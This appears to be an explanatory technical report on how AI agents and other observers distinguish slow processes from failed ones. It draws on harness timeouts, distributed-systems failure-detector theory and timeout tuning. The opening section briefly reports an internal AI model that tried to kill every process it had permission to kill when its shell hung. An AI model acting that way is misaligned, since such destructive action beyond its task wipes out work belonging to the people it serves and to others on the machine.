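# When agents mistake a slow process for a failed one

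## What does it mean to mistake slowness for failure?

An observer mistakes slowness for failure when it concludes that a silent process has died, although the process is still working and would have finished. The process may be a program on the same machine, a job on a remote server, or a language model run by another company. The observer may be a person at a terminal, a monitoring program that restarts servers, or an *agent*, which is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions through tools and reading the results. The mistake does harm only when the observer acts on it, either by starting the job a second time, which duplicates work, or by killing it, which loses work.

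Agents face this judgement often, because much of their work is running commands and waiting. In a trace of coding agents from the University of Washington's SyFI TraceLab, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) made up 56.9% of 743,819 tool calls. Most commands finish quickly, but a large share of tasks include at least one that doesn't. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined public runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Where the agent typed into a persistent terminal, 6.0% of calls hit a limit or were still running when control returned to the agent, and 56.1% of attempts at a task included at least one such call. Agents can react drastically. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine when its shell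 hung.

### Four states behind the same silence

Suppose an agent has started a database migration, a program that changes a database's structure and moves the stored records into the new form. After twenty-five minutes, the migration has printed nothing. It could be in any of four states.

The process may be *slow*, meaning it is still working and will finish. Goel's *Models of Distributed Systems*, lecture slides from the University of Toronto, lists ordinary causes: waits for the disk, operating-system scheduling, pauses while a program frees unused memory, and network congestion.

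The process may be *hung*, meaning that it still exists but will make no further progress. The classic cause is a deadlock, in which two parts of a program each wait for something the other holds. *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, from the manual for Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs and restarts server programs, describes a deadlocked program as running but "unable to make progress".

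The process may have *crashed*, so that it no longer exists. This is easy to detect on one machine, where the operating system reports the exit, but it may not be over a network. Course notes from UNSW distinguish a crash failure, in which a server halts, from a fail-stop failure, in which clients can detect that it has halted. If the migration runs on a remote server that has lost power, the agent may receive nothing over the connection. An agent's own software can also end a process without notifying the agent. Yang and colleagues observed a background program stop when the sub-agent that had launched it returned.

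Finally, the migration may be *waiting for input* because nobody has answered a prompt such as "Drop the old table? [y/N]". Yang and colleagues collected 158 command invocations that normally prompt for input before they act. They could test 125 of these at a terminal where nobody typed, and 123 waited until the researchers' harness ended them. They record this outcome as a hang, but unlike a deadlock, it can be resolved with a keystroke. Closing the input, so that the program finds nothing to read, ended most of the waits, but 18 of 156 invocations then reported success without having done what the command requested.

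All four can look the same from outside, where an observer sees only that no response has arrived. O'Reilly's *Chapter 9. Failure Detection*, from a textbook on databases, reserves "dead", "failed" and "crashed" for a process that has completely stopped, and uses "unresponsive", "faulty" and "slow" for one that an observer only suspects has failed. A *suspicion* is a revisable judgement that a process has failed, and a *false suspicion* is one about a process that is still working.

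Some interfaces partly show whether a job is slow or has failed. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, *Tasks* gives each long job one of five statuses: working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled. An agent can therefore see when a job is waiting for an answer. But it may not be able to detect a deadlock, because there is no status for a hang and a server may well keep reporting "working" after its job has stalled.

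### Two errors, and why they trade against each other

An observer of a silent process can mistakenly intervene while the process is still working, or keep waiting after it has failed. A *premature intervention* is a retry, kill, replacement or override of a process that would have finished if left alone. Waiting on a failed process wastes time and delays whatever depends on it.

With silence as the only evidence, the observer has one thing to adjust: the *timeout*, the length of silence after which it stops waiting. A shorter timeout catches dead processes sooner and live ones more often. O'Reilly presents this as a trade-off that is always there, and the migration shows its size. Suppose the agent has records of many earlier runs. Of the healthy ones, 50% finish within 12 minutes, 90% within 25, 99% within 60 and 99.8% within 120. A further 5% of all runs hang at the start and never finish.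 In a thousand runs, then, 950 are healthy and 50 hang. If the observer kills whatever is still going at the timeout, the two errors come out like this:

| Timeout | Healthy runs killed, of 950 | Total time spent waiting on the 50 hung runs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 475 | 10 hours |
| 25 minutes | 95 | about 21 hours |
| 60 minutes | 9 or 10 | 50 hours |
| 120 minutes | about 2 | 100 hours |

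Every row contains both errors. Even after two hours, a few healthy runs are still going, and where delays have no known upper limit, no timeout can establish with certainty that a run has failed.

Engineers face the same trade-off with real servers. Kubernetes restarts a program after a set number of failed health checks, so it can kill a slow-starting program before it is up. Tolerating more failures would help, but *KEP-950*, a Kubernetes design proposal, notes that this would also delay the restart of a program that starts normally and deadlocks later. *KEP-950* instead proposed a separate allowance for failures during start-up.

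That answer works because it adds information, and the trade-off is strict only when the observer can't add any. Yang and colleagues tried a crude watchdog that ended any command after one second of silence. It stopped 82 of 119 ordinary commands that were not waiting for input. Their detector, which uses the operating system to check what each process is waiting for, was about as fast and stopped none of them, but it missed 15% of the real waits for input.

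How far to favor one error over the other depends on how much harm each does. According to slides from the University at Buffalo, most failure detectors tolerate an occasional false suspicion but must catch every real failure, because a wrongly suspected process "need only rejoin as a new process". That is reasonable for one interchangeable server among hundreds, but a half-finished migration cannot simply rejoin, so the same approach may be a bad one there.

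### What the agent can see

A person running the migration at a desk sees a cursor, a clock and perhaps a disk light, but the agent sees only the text that its *harness* returns. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, sets their time limits and returns their output. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it and sends back the results.

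In the simplest version of that loop, the model writes a command, the harness starts it, and the model processes nothing more until the harness returns a result, even if that takes 25 minutes. Unless the harness includes the duration in the result, the model may not be able to tell a wait of two seconds from one of half an hour.

The model also has no internal clock. Garikaparthi (2026) writes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that it "observes tokens, not elapsed time". It has learned from its training text how long tasks usually take people, and a harness can supply the current time, but the model cannot directly observe its own speed or how much time has passed while it was generating. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that in an earlier test of whether agents notice that their information has gone stale, they kept failing even when given timestamps.

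So the agent can judge a silent process only when control returns, and the harness sets when that happens. Among the eight harnesses that Yang and colleagues tested, mini-SWE-agent kills a command after 30 seconds, Codex CLI returns control after 10 seconds, Gemini CLI requests termination after 300 seconds without activity, and three set no limit. Anthropic's Claude Code waits two minutes by default, or up to ten if the model requests it. It then usually moves the command to the background, with a message giving the elapsed limit and the file collecting its output.

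Under that last arrangement, a one-off scripted run with default settings would move the migration to the background at minute 2 and give it 10 more minutes. The harness would stop it at minute 12, when half of all healthy runs are still going. The model would not have misjudged the slowness. It would only have failed to ask for more time at the start, when it could have launched the migration in the background with a limit of up to two hours.

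The text a command returns can also mislead. Joshi notes that empty output looks like failure, and recommends returning an explicit sentence such as "(completed with no output)". A timeout report is worse, because it is easy to read as a report about the process when it only records how long the observer waited. In a test, Joshi's own harness reported that a command with a 3-second limit had timed out while it was still running, and the command went on to complete its side effect.

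The agent causes some of the silence itself. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replays a 232-second software build in which the compiler could print the name of each of 66 files as it started on them. The agent had sent the output through a filter that passes on only the last five lines, and only at the end. In the paper's own runs, agents hid or redirected output in this way for about five-sixths of tool time. The harness had already switched off progress bars before the tool started. Knowing the command does not make up for the missing output, because the load on the machine affected run time more than anything on the command line did. Recorded commands finished about ten times faster when replayed on an idle machine.

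Some agent harnesses return more information than a bare timeout. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes an interim reply saying that the job is still running in the background. In *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), the agent's instructions define an exit code that means "not yet finished" and say the agent can fetch more output, type something into the process, interrupt it, or run it again with a longer limit. But *BOXBOX* (2026) observes that each time a tool returns control to the agent, the model must be called again and process the whole conversation. Its revised tool waits up to 180 seconds per call, returns early if the command finishes, and otherwise supplies a snapshot of progress.

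### The ladder of interventions

An agent that has regained control while a migration is producing no output can do more than wait or kill it. Its options range roughly from mild to forceful.

| Step | What it means for the migration | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Let it run | Nothing to reverse, though the time is gone |
| Inspect | Read the log, or list the database's active queries | Nothing to reverse, if the look is read-only |
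| Ask | Request a status from the process or from whoever runs it | Nothing to reverse |
| Retry | Start a second run, perhaps while the first is alive | Only sometimes |
| Cancel | Request that it stop and clean up | The run is over, but the data may be in good order |
| Kill | End it at once, with no clean-up | No |
| Replace | Restore a backup and migrate that instead | Seldom: newer records may be missing |
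| Override | Remove the lock that keeps a second migration out | No, once something has gone through |

Cancelling a process and killing it are easy to confuse, but they work differently. On Linux and similar systems, the usual request to stop is the signal SIGTERM, which a program can catch so that it can close its files before it exits. According to Debian's manual, a program cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, so it has no chance to do this. *Signals*, a chapter of a beginners' guide to the Linux shell, calls it common sense to start with SIGTERM for this reason. Under the Model Context Protocol, cancellation is cooperative, and the server may acknowledge the request but keep working.

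Pausing a process is one forceful act that can be undone. SIGSTOP freezes the process and SIGCONT lets it continue, so an agent worried that a job is doing damage can halt it and think. This is a poor way to leave a migration for long, because a frozen process keeps its locks.

Retrying seems like a mild response to a slow process, but it is often riskier than it seems. It is safe when the action is *idempotent*, meaning that it has the same effect whether it happens once or several times. Setting a price to £10 is idempotent, but raising it by £1 is not, because each retry raises it again. Retrying a migration that is still running means two copies run at once, so it is better to know beforehand whether the migration is idempotent.

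*Escalation* is a move to a more forceful intervention after a milder one has not helped. In everyday speech the word can also mean passing a problem up to a manager. This report calls handing the decision to a person *referral*, because its effects are nearly the opposite. An agent that lists the active queries, finds the result unclear, sends SIGTERM and then sends SIGKILL has escalated twice. An agent that writes to the database's owner, "No output for 25 minutes, one query still active, shall I stop it?", and leaves the migration alone has made a referral. An agent can make a referral at any stage without harming the process. However, the owner may be asleep, and the agent then has to interpret the lack of a reply as well as the lack of output.

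## Can an observer ever be sure that a silent process has failed?

An observer can be sure from silence alone that a process has failed only if delays have a known limit. Otherwise, it needs another source that can report the failure. For example, when a remote migration prints nothing and the database's owner does not reply, waiting longer may not help the agent interpret either silence.

### Two runs that look the same

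Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) defines the *asynchronous model* as one with no bound on message delay, clock drift, or the time a process needs to take a step. A message to a working process eventually arrives, but it may take a second or a year. A process fails only by crashing, and it never recovers. The model is deliberately pessimistic because heavy or unexpected workloads can break any timing assumption a programmer builds in.

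Suppose the migration runs on a remote server that reports to the agent every minute. In run A, the server loses power just after its third report. In run B, the server is healthy, but the network delays every report after the third. At minute 25, the agent has received the same three reports in both runs. If it declares the server dead at that point, it is right in run A and wrong in run B. If it waits two hours instead, the network in run B could delay the reports for longer than that. The same is true of any finite wait, so the agent must either risk declaring a healthy server dead or never declare a server dead.

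A more elaborate rule doesn't solve this problem. The agent could send the server a question, but the network can delay the answer too. An accurate clock doesn't help because it shows the same time in both runs. If the agent decides at random and has a 90% chance of declaring the server dead in run A, it has the same chance in run B. As Chandy and Misra explain, a process has access only to its own state, so it can learn about other processes only from messages.

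Replies are much better evidence than silence. In the tests described in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022), a process that answers properly is working, while one that times out may have failed or may only be slow. Even a reply only shows that the process was alive when it replied, since it may have crashed a moment later.

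### How one possible crash can block agreement

The uncertainty also causes trouble when several processes must agree on what to do. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) gives a simple example. If every message between two halves of a group of servers is delayed, neither half can tell whether the other is slow or dead. If the system has to survive the loss of half its servers, each half must eventually act alone. Halves that started with different proposals will then reach different decisions before the delayed messages arrive.

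Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that the possibility of a single crash can prevent processes from ever reaching a decision. They studied *consensus*, in which each process starts with a 0 or a 1 and all processes that decide must choose the same value. Both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out protocols that always choose the same one. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. Even so, every deterministic protocol that meets these conditions has a possible run in which no process ever decides, although at most one has failed.

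The proof follows a system that never makes up its mind. Call a state *undecided* if both outcomes are still reachable from it.

1. **Some starting state is undecided.** Suppose instead that the inputs always fixed the outcome. Then there would be two starting states that differ in the input of only one process, p, and lead to different outcomes. But p might crash before sending anything. The other processes would then see no difference between the two states and would have to make the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.
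2. **The system can stay undecided.** Take an undecided state and any message waiting for delivery. Fischer and colleagues show that some order of events delivers this message and still leaves both outcomes open. Otherwise, the outcome would at some point depend on the order of two steps by a single process. The others must be able to decide even if that process has halted, and in that case they cannot know which step came first.
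3. **This can go on forever.** By repeating the second step for each process in turn, one gets a run in which every process keeps working, every message arrives, and nobody decides.

No process crashes in this endless run. The protocol gets stuck only because it has to allow for a crash.

Real systems can still reach agreement, because the theorem proves only that a bad run exists, and that run may be very unlikely. Fischer and colleagues suggest making more realistic timing assumptions or weakening the requirements, for example by requiring a decision with probability 1 instead of in every run. They also give a protocol that works if a majority of processes are alive at the start and none dies later.

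The argument from the two runs is enough for an agent watching a migration alone, since that agent has no one it must agree with. Consensus becomes relevant when agents share control, for example when two agents must decide which of them will restart the migration.

### Completeness and accuracy

Chandra and Toueg looked for a way around the theorem by allowing observers to make mistakes. They give each process a *failure detector*, a module that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. A detector can add a process by mistake and remove it later, and two detectors may have different lists. Harvard's distributed systems lecture *Failure detectors* says that calling them "a fancy name for timeouts" isn't far off. Chandra and Toueg asked readers not to think of them this way, because they wanted to prove what an algorithm can achieve with information of a given quality, however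 a detector obtains it.

They measure that quality by *completeness*, which means suspecting the processes that crash, and *accuracy*, which means not suspecting the ones that haven't. A *correct* process here is one that never crashes during the run.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Every correct process eventually suspects every crashed process, permanently |
| Weak completeness | For each crashed process, at least one correct process eventually suspects it, permanently |
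| Strong accuracy | Nobody suspects a process before it crashes |
| Weak accuracy | There is at least one correct process that nobody ever suspects |
| Eventual strong accuracy | After some time, no correct process suspects any correct process |
| Eventual weak accuracy | After some time, there is at least one correct process that no correct process suspects |

Strong completeness and strong accuracy are each easy to achieve alone. A detector that permanently suspects every process, which Aspnes calls paranoid, has strong completeness because its suspects include every crashed process. A detector that suspects no process has strong accuracy because it never suspects a live one. Neither detector provides any information about failures. An agent that kills every job as soon as it goes quiet behaves much like the paranoid detector, and an agent that waits forever behaves like the detector that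 suspects nothing.

Two forms of completeness and four of accuracy make eight classes. The diamond stands for "eventually".

| | Strong accuracy | Weak accuracy | Eventual strong accuracy | Eventual weak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong completeness** | Perfect (P) | Strong (S) | Eventually perfect (◇P) | Eventually strong (◇S) |
| **Weak completeness** | Q | Weak (W) | ◇Q | Eventually weak (◇W) |

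The two rows are equivalent because processes can turn weak completeness into strong completeness by regularly sending each other their lists of suspects. Each process adds the names it receives, so suspicion of a crashed process spreads to all the others. It removes a name when it gets a message from that suspect, so a live process can get itself taken off the lists.

The columns differ more. With a detector of class S, processes can reach consensus however many of them crash, as long as one survives. With ◇S or even ◇W, they can reach it if a majority stays up. ◇W is a surprisingly low requirement, since a ◇W detector may make infinitely many mistakes, and some healthy processes may be suspected by all the others for the entire run.

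But weak accuracy is of little use to the owner of a particular job. It guarantees only that there is some healthy process that observers will never suspect, and that process need not be the migration. An agent that watches one job needs strong accuracy about that job, or at least eventual strong accuracy.

### A timeout that grows after each mistake

In a fully asynchronous system, no algorithm can implement even ◇W, because processes could use it to reach consensus, which Fischer and colleagues had shown to be impossible. A detector therefore needs some assumption about time. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proposed assumptions weak enough to be realistic, known as *partial synchrony*. In one version, a limit on delay always holds, but its value is unknown. In the other, the value is known, but the limit only starts to hold at some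 unknown moment, called the *global stabilization time*.

A programmer could simply guess a limit and count every slower process as faulty. Dwork and colleagues reject this, because if the guess is too low, all the processes could soon count as faulty. Chandra and Toueg describe a detector that corrects its guess instead. It uses *heartbeats*, regular messages by which a process shows that it is alive:

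1. Every process regularly sends a heartbeat to all the others.
2. Each observer keeps a separate timeout for each process it watches, starting from some default.
3. If no heartbeat arrives from a process within its timeout, the observer adds it to the list of suspects.
4. If a heartbeat later arrives from a suspect, the observer knows that it made a mistake. It removes the suspect from the list and lengthens that process's timeout by one unit.

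Suppose the timeout starts at 12 seconds and grows by one second with each mistake, and that once the network settles, healthy processes never leave more than 30 seconds between heartbeats. From then on, the observer can falsely suspect a given process at most 18 more times, because 18 mistakes raise the timeout to 30 seconds.

The general proof works in the same way. A crashed process stops sending heartbeats, so every observer eventually times out and suspects it permanently, which gives strong completeness. Now suppose that an observer falsely suspected a live process infinitely often. Each mistake would lengthen the timeout until it exceeded the true limit. No false suspicion could occur after that, which contradicts the assumption. The number of mistakes is therefore finite, and the next heartbeat after the last mistake ends the suspicion permanently. The detector is thus eventually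 perfect, even if the limits are unknown and hold only after an unknown time.

The proof fails if there is no limit on the gaps between heartbeats. They could be 13 seconds, then 14, then 15, each slightly longer than the current timeout, and the observer would never stop making mistakes. Under partial synchrony it does eventually stop, but it can never know which mistake was its last.

No real network stays within its limits forever, but Dwork and colleagues note that it has to do so only long enough for the processes to reach agreement. If the network exceeds its limits before then, their protocols may stall, but they never produce conflicting decisions.

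Practical systems often rely on probability rather than certainty. *AllConcur* (Poke, Hoefler and Glass, 2016) describes a system for coordinating servers in which heartbeats make completeness easy to achieve. If engineers know how message delays are distributed, they can estimate how likely the failure detector is to be accurate, but they can't guarantee that it will be.

*Implémentation asynchrone de détecteurs de fautes sans connaître les participants* (2007), by Sens, Arantes and colleagues, describes a detector for mobile networks that uses no timers. A node sends a query to its neighbors, waits for a fixed number of replies, however long they take, and then suspects any known neighbor that has not answered. If ten nodes are in range, counting itself, and at most three can crash, it waits for seven replies, counting its own. The method needs an assumption about the order of replies in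 place of one about delay: eventually, at least one healthy node must always be among the first to answer its neighbors.

### What changes when the observer can kill

A false suspicion does little harm while it is only an entry in a list. In the consensus algorithm for ◇S, which Aspnes explains, one process acts as coordinator in each round and proposes a value. The others wait until they either receive the proposal or suspect the coordinator. A process that suspects the coordinator sends a refusal and moves to the next round, which has a new coordinator. A value becomes final only after a majority has accepted it, and later coordinators must ask a majority which value it holds. Since any two majorities overlap, they will find the accepted value. A false suspicion may therefore waste a round, but it cannot lead to two different decisions.

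Chandra and Toueg can recommend fairly short timeouts, close to the average delay, because a suspected process keeps working and still receives the same messages as the other processes. They contrast this with Isis, a toolkit that forces a suspected process out of the system so that the suspicion comes true. Isis needed timeouts closer to the worst-case delay, and at the time its timeouts were longer than ten seconds.

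An agent is in the same position as Isis if it kills the processes it suspects. In the earlier example, 95 of 950 healthy migrations were still running after 25 minutes. An agent that marks all 95 as suspects and reads their logs can withdraw the suspicion when they finish, but an agent that kills them loses them all. The proofs about unreliable detectors depend on the suspect staying alive, so they do not apply to an agent that kills its suspects.

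Killing a silent process also removes the evidence used to lengthen the timeout. The observer discovers that it suspected a process wrongly only when that process sends another heartbeat, which a killed process cannot do. If an agent kills a migration at minute 25, it will never see that the migration would have finished at minute 31. It may well record the kill as a correctly handled hang and use the same timeout next time.

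An agent acting only on real failures would need much better information than consensus requires. Chandra and Toueg discuss a comparable problem, *terminating reliable broadcast*, in which a designated sender should send one message to every process. Each process must eventually either deliver the message or report that the sender is faulty, and it may report a fault only if the sender really is faulty. Perfect detectors are enough to solve this problem, but detectors of class S, ◇P or ◇S are not, even if at most one process can crash.

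### Exits and endless loops on one machine

If the migration runs on the same machine as the harness, the operating system reports its exit without a timeout. On Linux, the kernel (the core of the operating system) keeps the exit status for the process that launched the program. A harness therefore has a perfect detector for crashes of programs it launched itself, as long as the machine and its operating system are working.

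The record shows that the process has ended, but not that the data is in good order. If the migration runs on another machine, the remote kernel's report has to cross the network and can be delayed like any other message.

Hangs are harder to detect than crashes because the process still exists. The theory of crash detection only partly covers them. Fischer and colleagues count a process as faulty only if it stops taking steps, so a program in an endless loop counts as healthy. Heartbeats may not reveal a hang either, because one part of a program can keep sending them after the part doing the migration has deadlocked.

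No method can determine for every program whether it will eventually finish, even by examining its code and memory. This result goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a given program, run on a given input, would finish. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's code and uses the checker to find out whether that program would finish if run on its own code. D loops forever if the result is that the program would finish, and stops otherwise. When D runs on its own code, it does the opposite of the checker's result, so no such checker can exist.

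An observer on a network lacks information that someone standing next to the server might have. But even an observer with all the information about a program has no general method for predicting whether it will finish, and waiting gives an answer only if it does.

Real computers have finite memory, which in principle makes the question decidable. A program that receives nothing from outside must either stop or return to an exact earlier state, and if it returns to one, it will loop forever. But a gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so this doesn't help in practice. A database migration also depends on things outside itself, such as locks held by other users.

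The impossibility result rules out a method that works for all programs, but an observer can still be certain in particular cases. For example, a database can detect that two transactions are deadlocked, each waiting for a lock that the other won't release. Both will wait until something intervenes.

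## How long should an observer wait before suspecting failure?

An observer that can't be certain whether a process has failed should wait until a healthy process would rarely have been silent for so long. The wait depends on how often the observer can tolerate being wrong and on how healthy processes usually behave, which it has to learn from records.

### Measuring speed and accuracy

Chandra and Toueg's classes of failure detectors describe what a detector must eventually do, but set no deadline. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) points out that a detector can meet such a standard even if it takes an hour to notice a crash, which makes it useless to a program that must reach consensus many times a minute.

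Three measures describe how quickly and accurately an observer detects a crash. *Detection time* runs from the crash until the observer starts to suspect the process permanently. *Mistake recurrence time* runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next. *Mistake duration* is the time the observer takes to withdraw a false suspicion.

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires both how often it wrongly suspects a healthy process and how long each mistake lasts, because two detectors can be right for the same percentage of the time and still differ in both. Suppose one detector repeatedly trusts a healthy process for 12 seconds and then suspects it for 4, while another trusts it for 3 seconds and suspects it for 1. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. If every suspicion triggers a restart, it also causes four times as many restarts.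 Mistake duration matters more to an agent that only holds back new work while it suspects a server, and doesn't matter to one that kills any process it suspects.

A common heartbeat detector starts its timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. Chen and colleagues found two flaws in this design. The first is that a fast heartbeat makes a false suspicion more likely. Suppose a process sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the observer uses a 12-second timer. If one heartbeat takes a second to arrive, the next can take up to 3 seconds without causing a suspicion, but if the first arrives almost instantly, the next can take only 2 seconds. The second flaw is that the timer can be slow to detect a crash. If the last heartbeat before the crash takes a minute to arrive, the observer starts the 12-second timer a minute late.

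Chen and colleagues fix both flaws by counting from when the process sends each heartbeat. The process sends a heartbeat every η seconds, and the observer checks δ seconds after each one is due to be sent. At the check for heartbeat 7, the observer trusts the process if heartbeat 7 or a later one has arrived. Otherwise, it suspects the process until one does. Detection never takes longer than δ + η, however badly the network behaves. No other detector with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time is more likely to be right at a random moment. The basic version needs synchronized clocks.

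The method can also calculate the settings from an application's requirements. In the paper's example, the application needs crashes detected within 30 seconds, at most one mistake a month on average, and mistakes corrected within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delivers the rest in 0.02 seconds on average. The method gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and a δ of 20.03 seconds. With these settings, a false suspicion requires three heartbeats in a row to be lost or late.

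If the heartbeat interval stays the same and only δ changes, the paper's formulas give the following:

| Limit on detection time | Average time between mistakes | Average length of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 4.7 hours | 2 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 55 days | 5 seconds |
| 40 seconds | 26 years | 8 seconds |

Each extra 10 seconds of waiting makes mistakes more than a hundred times rarer, because one more heartbeat has to go missing, but it doesn't make them shorter. A mistake ends when the next heartbeat arrives, so sending heartbeats more often shortens mistakes but adds traffic. The 20-second detector has the shortest mistakes only because most of them come from a heartbeat that is a fraction of a second late.

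These figures hold only if the network loses each heartbeat independently of the others. Real losses often come in clusters, and then the 26 years can shrink to days.

### TCP's retransmission timer

A sender using the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the internet's traffic, must also decide how long to wait for the receiver to acknowledge data before sending it again. If no acknowledgement comes, the data may be lost or the reply may be slow. *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, Allman and colleagues, 2011), also known as RFC 6298, sets out the standard rule.

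The sender measures the *round-trip time*, from sending data to receiving the acknowledgement. It keeps a running average of these times and a running estimate of how much they vary:

- After the first measurement R, the average is R and the variation is R/2.
- After each later measurement R′, the new variation is ¾ of the old variation plus ¼ of the gap between R′ and the old average.
- The new average is then ⅞ of the old average plus ⅛ of R′.
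- The timeout is the average plus four times the variation, and at least one second.

Here is the calculation for a slow connection on which the third reply takes twice as long as the others:

| Measurement | Average | Variation | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 s | 0.80 s | 0.40 s | 2.40 s |
| 0.80 s | 0.80 s | 0.30 s | 2.00 s |
| 1.60 s | 0.90 s | 0.425 s | 2.60 s |
| 0.80 s | 0.89 s | 0.34 s | 2.26 s |

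The slow reply raises the average by only 0.1 seconds but the timeout by 0.6. If replies were steady from then on, the variation would shrink toward zero and the timeout would fall to its one-second minimum. According to Saylor Academy's *TCP's Retransmission Timeout*, an earlier formula worked poorly in practice because it did not properly account for variation. Van Jacobson proposed the improved version in 1988.

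When the timer expires, the sender transmits the data again and doubles the timeout. In the example, it would wait 2.26 seconds, then about 4.5, then about 9. Doubling the timeout eases the load on a congested network and allows for error in the estimate. If the connection has suddenly become five times slower, every message will time out until the timeout exceeds the new round-trip time.

Resending a message makes the round-trip time ambiguous. Suppose the sender transmits data at second 0, resends it at second 2.26, and receives an acknowledgement at second 2.5. The round trip took 2.5 seconds if the reply is to the original, but only 0.24 seconds if it is to the copy. A sender that wrongly assumed the shorter time would lower its timeout just when the connection had slowed down, and would then resend even more. *Karn's rule* therefore excludes measurements from data sent more than once,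 unless a timestamp shows which copy the reply belongs to. An agent that starts a job twice needs a similar label, such as a run number in the log. Otherwise, it may credit the second run with a result from the first.

### A suspicion level instead of a yes or no

An observer's doubt grows gradually during a silence, but a timeout changes the judgment from "working" to "failed" all at once. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) describes a detector that instead outputs a number, φ (phi), which rises as the silence continues. Each application can have its own threshold for acting.

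The detector records the gaps between recent heartbeats and calculates their mean and standard deviation. It assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and works out how likely it is that a heartbeat would come even later than the current moment. Then

φ = −log₁₀(probability that the heartbeat comes still later).

A φ of 1 means that 10% of heartbeats would take longer than this, a φ of 2 means 1%, and a φ of 3 means 0.1%. Suppose the gaps average 10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds:

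| Time since last heartbeat | Chance of an even longer gap | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 50% | 0.3 |
| 12 s | 16% | 0.8 |
| 14 s | 2.3% | 1.6 |
| 16 s | 0.13% | 2.9 |
| 18 s | 0.003% | 4.5 |

If the network becomes less regular and the standard deviation rises to 4 seconds, a silence of 16 seconds gives a φ of only 1.2. The observer therefore waits longer before φ reaches the same threshold. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* describes this behavior in current software for running programs across groups of servers.

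Hayashibara and colleagues illustrate the use of several thresholds with a master process that hands out jobs to workers. At a low φ, the master stops sending new jobs to a silent worker. At a moderate φ, it cancels the worker's unfinished jobs and gives them to others. It removes the worker and releases its resources only at a high φ. The master therefore requires stronger evidence of failure for responses that are more disruptive and harder to reverse.

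φ describes only how healthy processes behave, so a φ of 1 does not mean a 90% chance that the process has failed. In the migration example, φ reaches 1 at 25 minutes, when 10% of healthy runs are still going. Out of a thousand runs, that is 95 healthy runs alongside the 50 that hang, so a run still going at 25 minutes is healthy about two times out of three. At 60 minutes, where φ is 2, the chance that it is healthy is about one in six. If hangs were ten times rarer, a run still going at 60 minutes would more likely than not be healthy.

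The probabilities are also accurate only if the gaps between heartbeats follow the assumed bell curve. Hayashibara and colleagues tested the detector for a week on a connection from Switzerland to Japan, with about ten heartbeats a second. Neither machine failed, so every suspicion was false. The rate of mistakes fell sharply as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2. It fell sharply again between 8 and 12, because single lost heartbeats no longer caused suspicions. Under the bell curve, a φ of 8 means a one in a hundred million chance that a suspicion is false. But the network lost about 0.4% of the heartbeats, and each loss left a gap that would be practically impossible under that curve.

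Losses also came in bursts, the five longest lasting from about 51 seconds to almost two minutes. On that connection, the 40-second detector from the earlier table, which was supposed to go 26 years between mistakes, would have made at least five in a week. The error comes from assuming that losses are independent, so a more sophisticated formula based on the same assumption would not fix it.

In the week's data, the φ detector performed about as well as the one by Chen and colleagues, slightly better with short detection times and slightly worse with long ones. Its main advantage is therefore flexibility, which not everyone needs. In Assembla's *Replace the PhiAccrualDetector with a simple timeout detector*, a developer discussion from 2013, one participant observed that tuning the detector mostly meant setting one value, the longest acceptable pause between heartbeats.

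### Asking others before suspecting

A longer wait is no help if the fault lies in the connection between the observer and the process. Das, Gupta and Motivala, in *SWIM* (2002), describe a protocol in which an observer asks other machines to check before it suspects anyone. SWIM keeps a list of the working members of a group of servers. Each member repeatedly does the following:

1. It picks another member and sends it a short message, a *ping*.
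2. If no reply arrives in time, it asks several other members to ping the same target and pass on any reply.
3. If it still has no reply at the end of the round, it marks the target as suspected and spreads the news through the group.
4. The suspect can respond with a message that it is alive. If no such message arrives before a further timeout, the group declares it failed and removes it.

The helpers use different network paths, so a fault on one path is less likely to make a healthy server look failed. They also reduce false alarms when the network loses messages at random. If it loses 10% of messages, a direct check fails 19% of the time, because both the ping and the reply must get through. A check through a helper needs four messages to get through, so it fails 34% of the time. With one helper, both checks fail in about 6.5% of rounds, and with three helpers, all four checks fail in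 about 0.8%.

Even 0.8% would be too high if a single failed round removed a healthy server, since members check each other all day. SWIM therefore gives suspects time to respond. Das and colleagues tested the protocol with 10% message loss and one helper, while 17 processes tried to join a group. Without the suspicion step, the group settled at two members in the basic version and four in a version that spread news more reliably. With the suspicion step, it settled at 12, still five short of the full group. They note that more helpers or a longer suspicion timeout would have made the protocol more robust. Duarte and colleagues likewise advise observers to wait for more than one timeout before suspecting a process.

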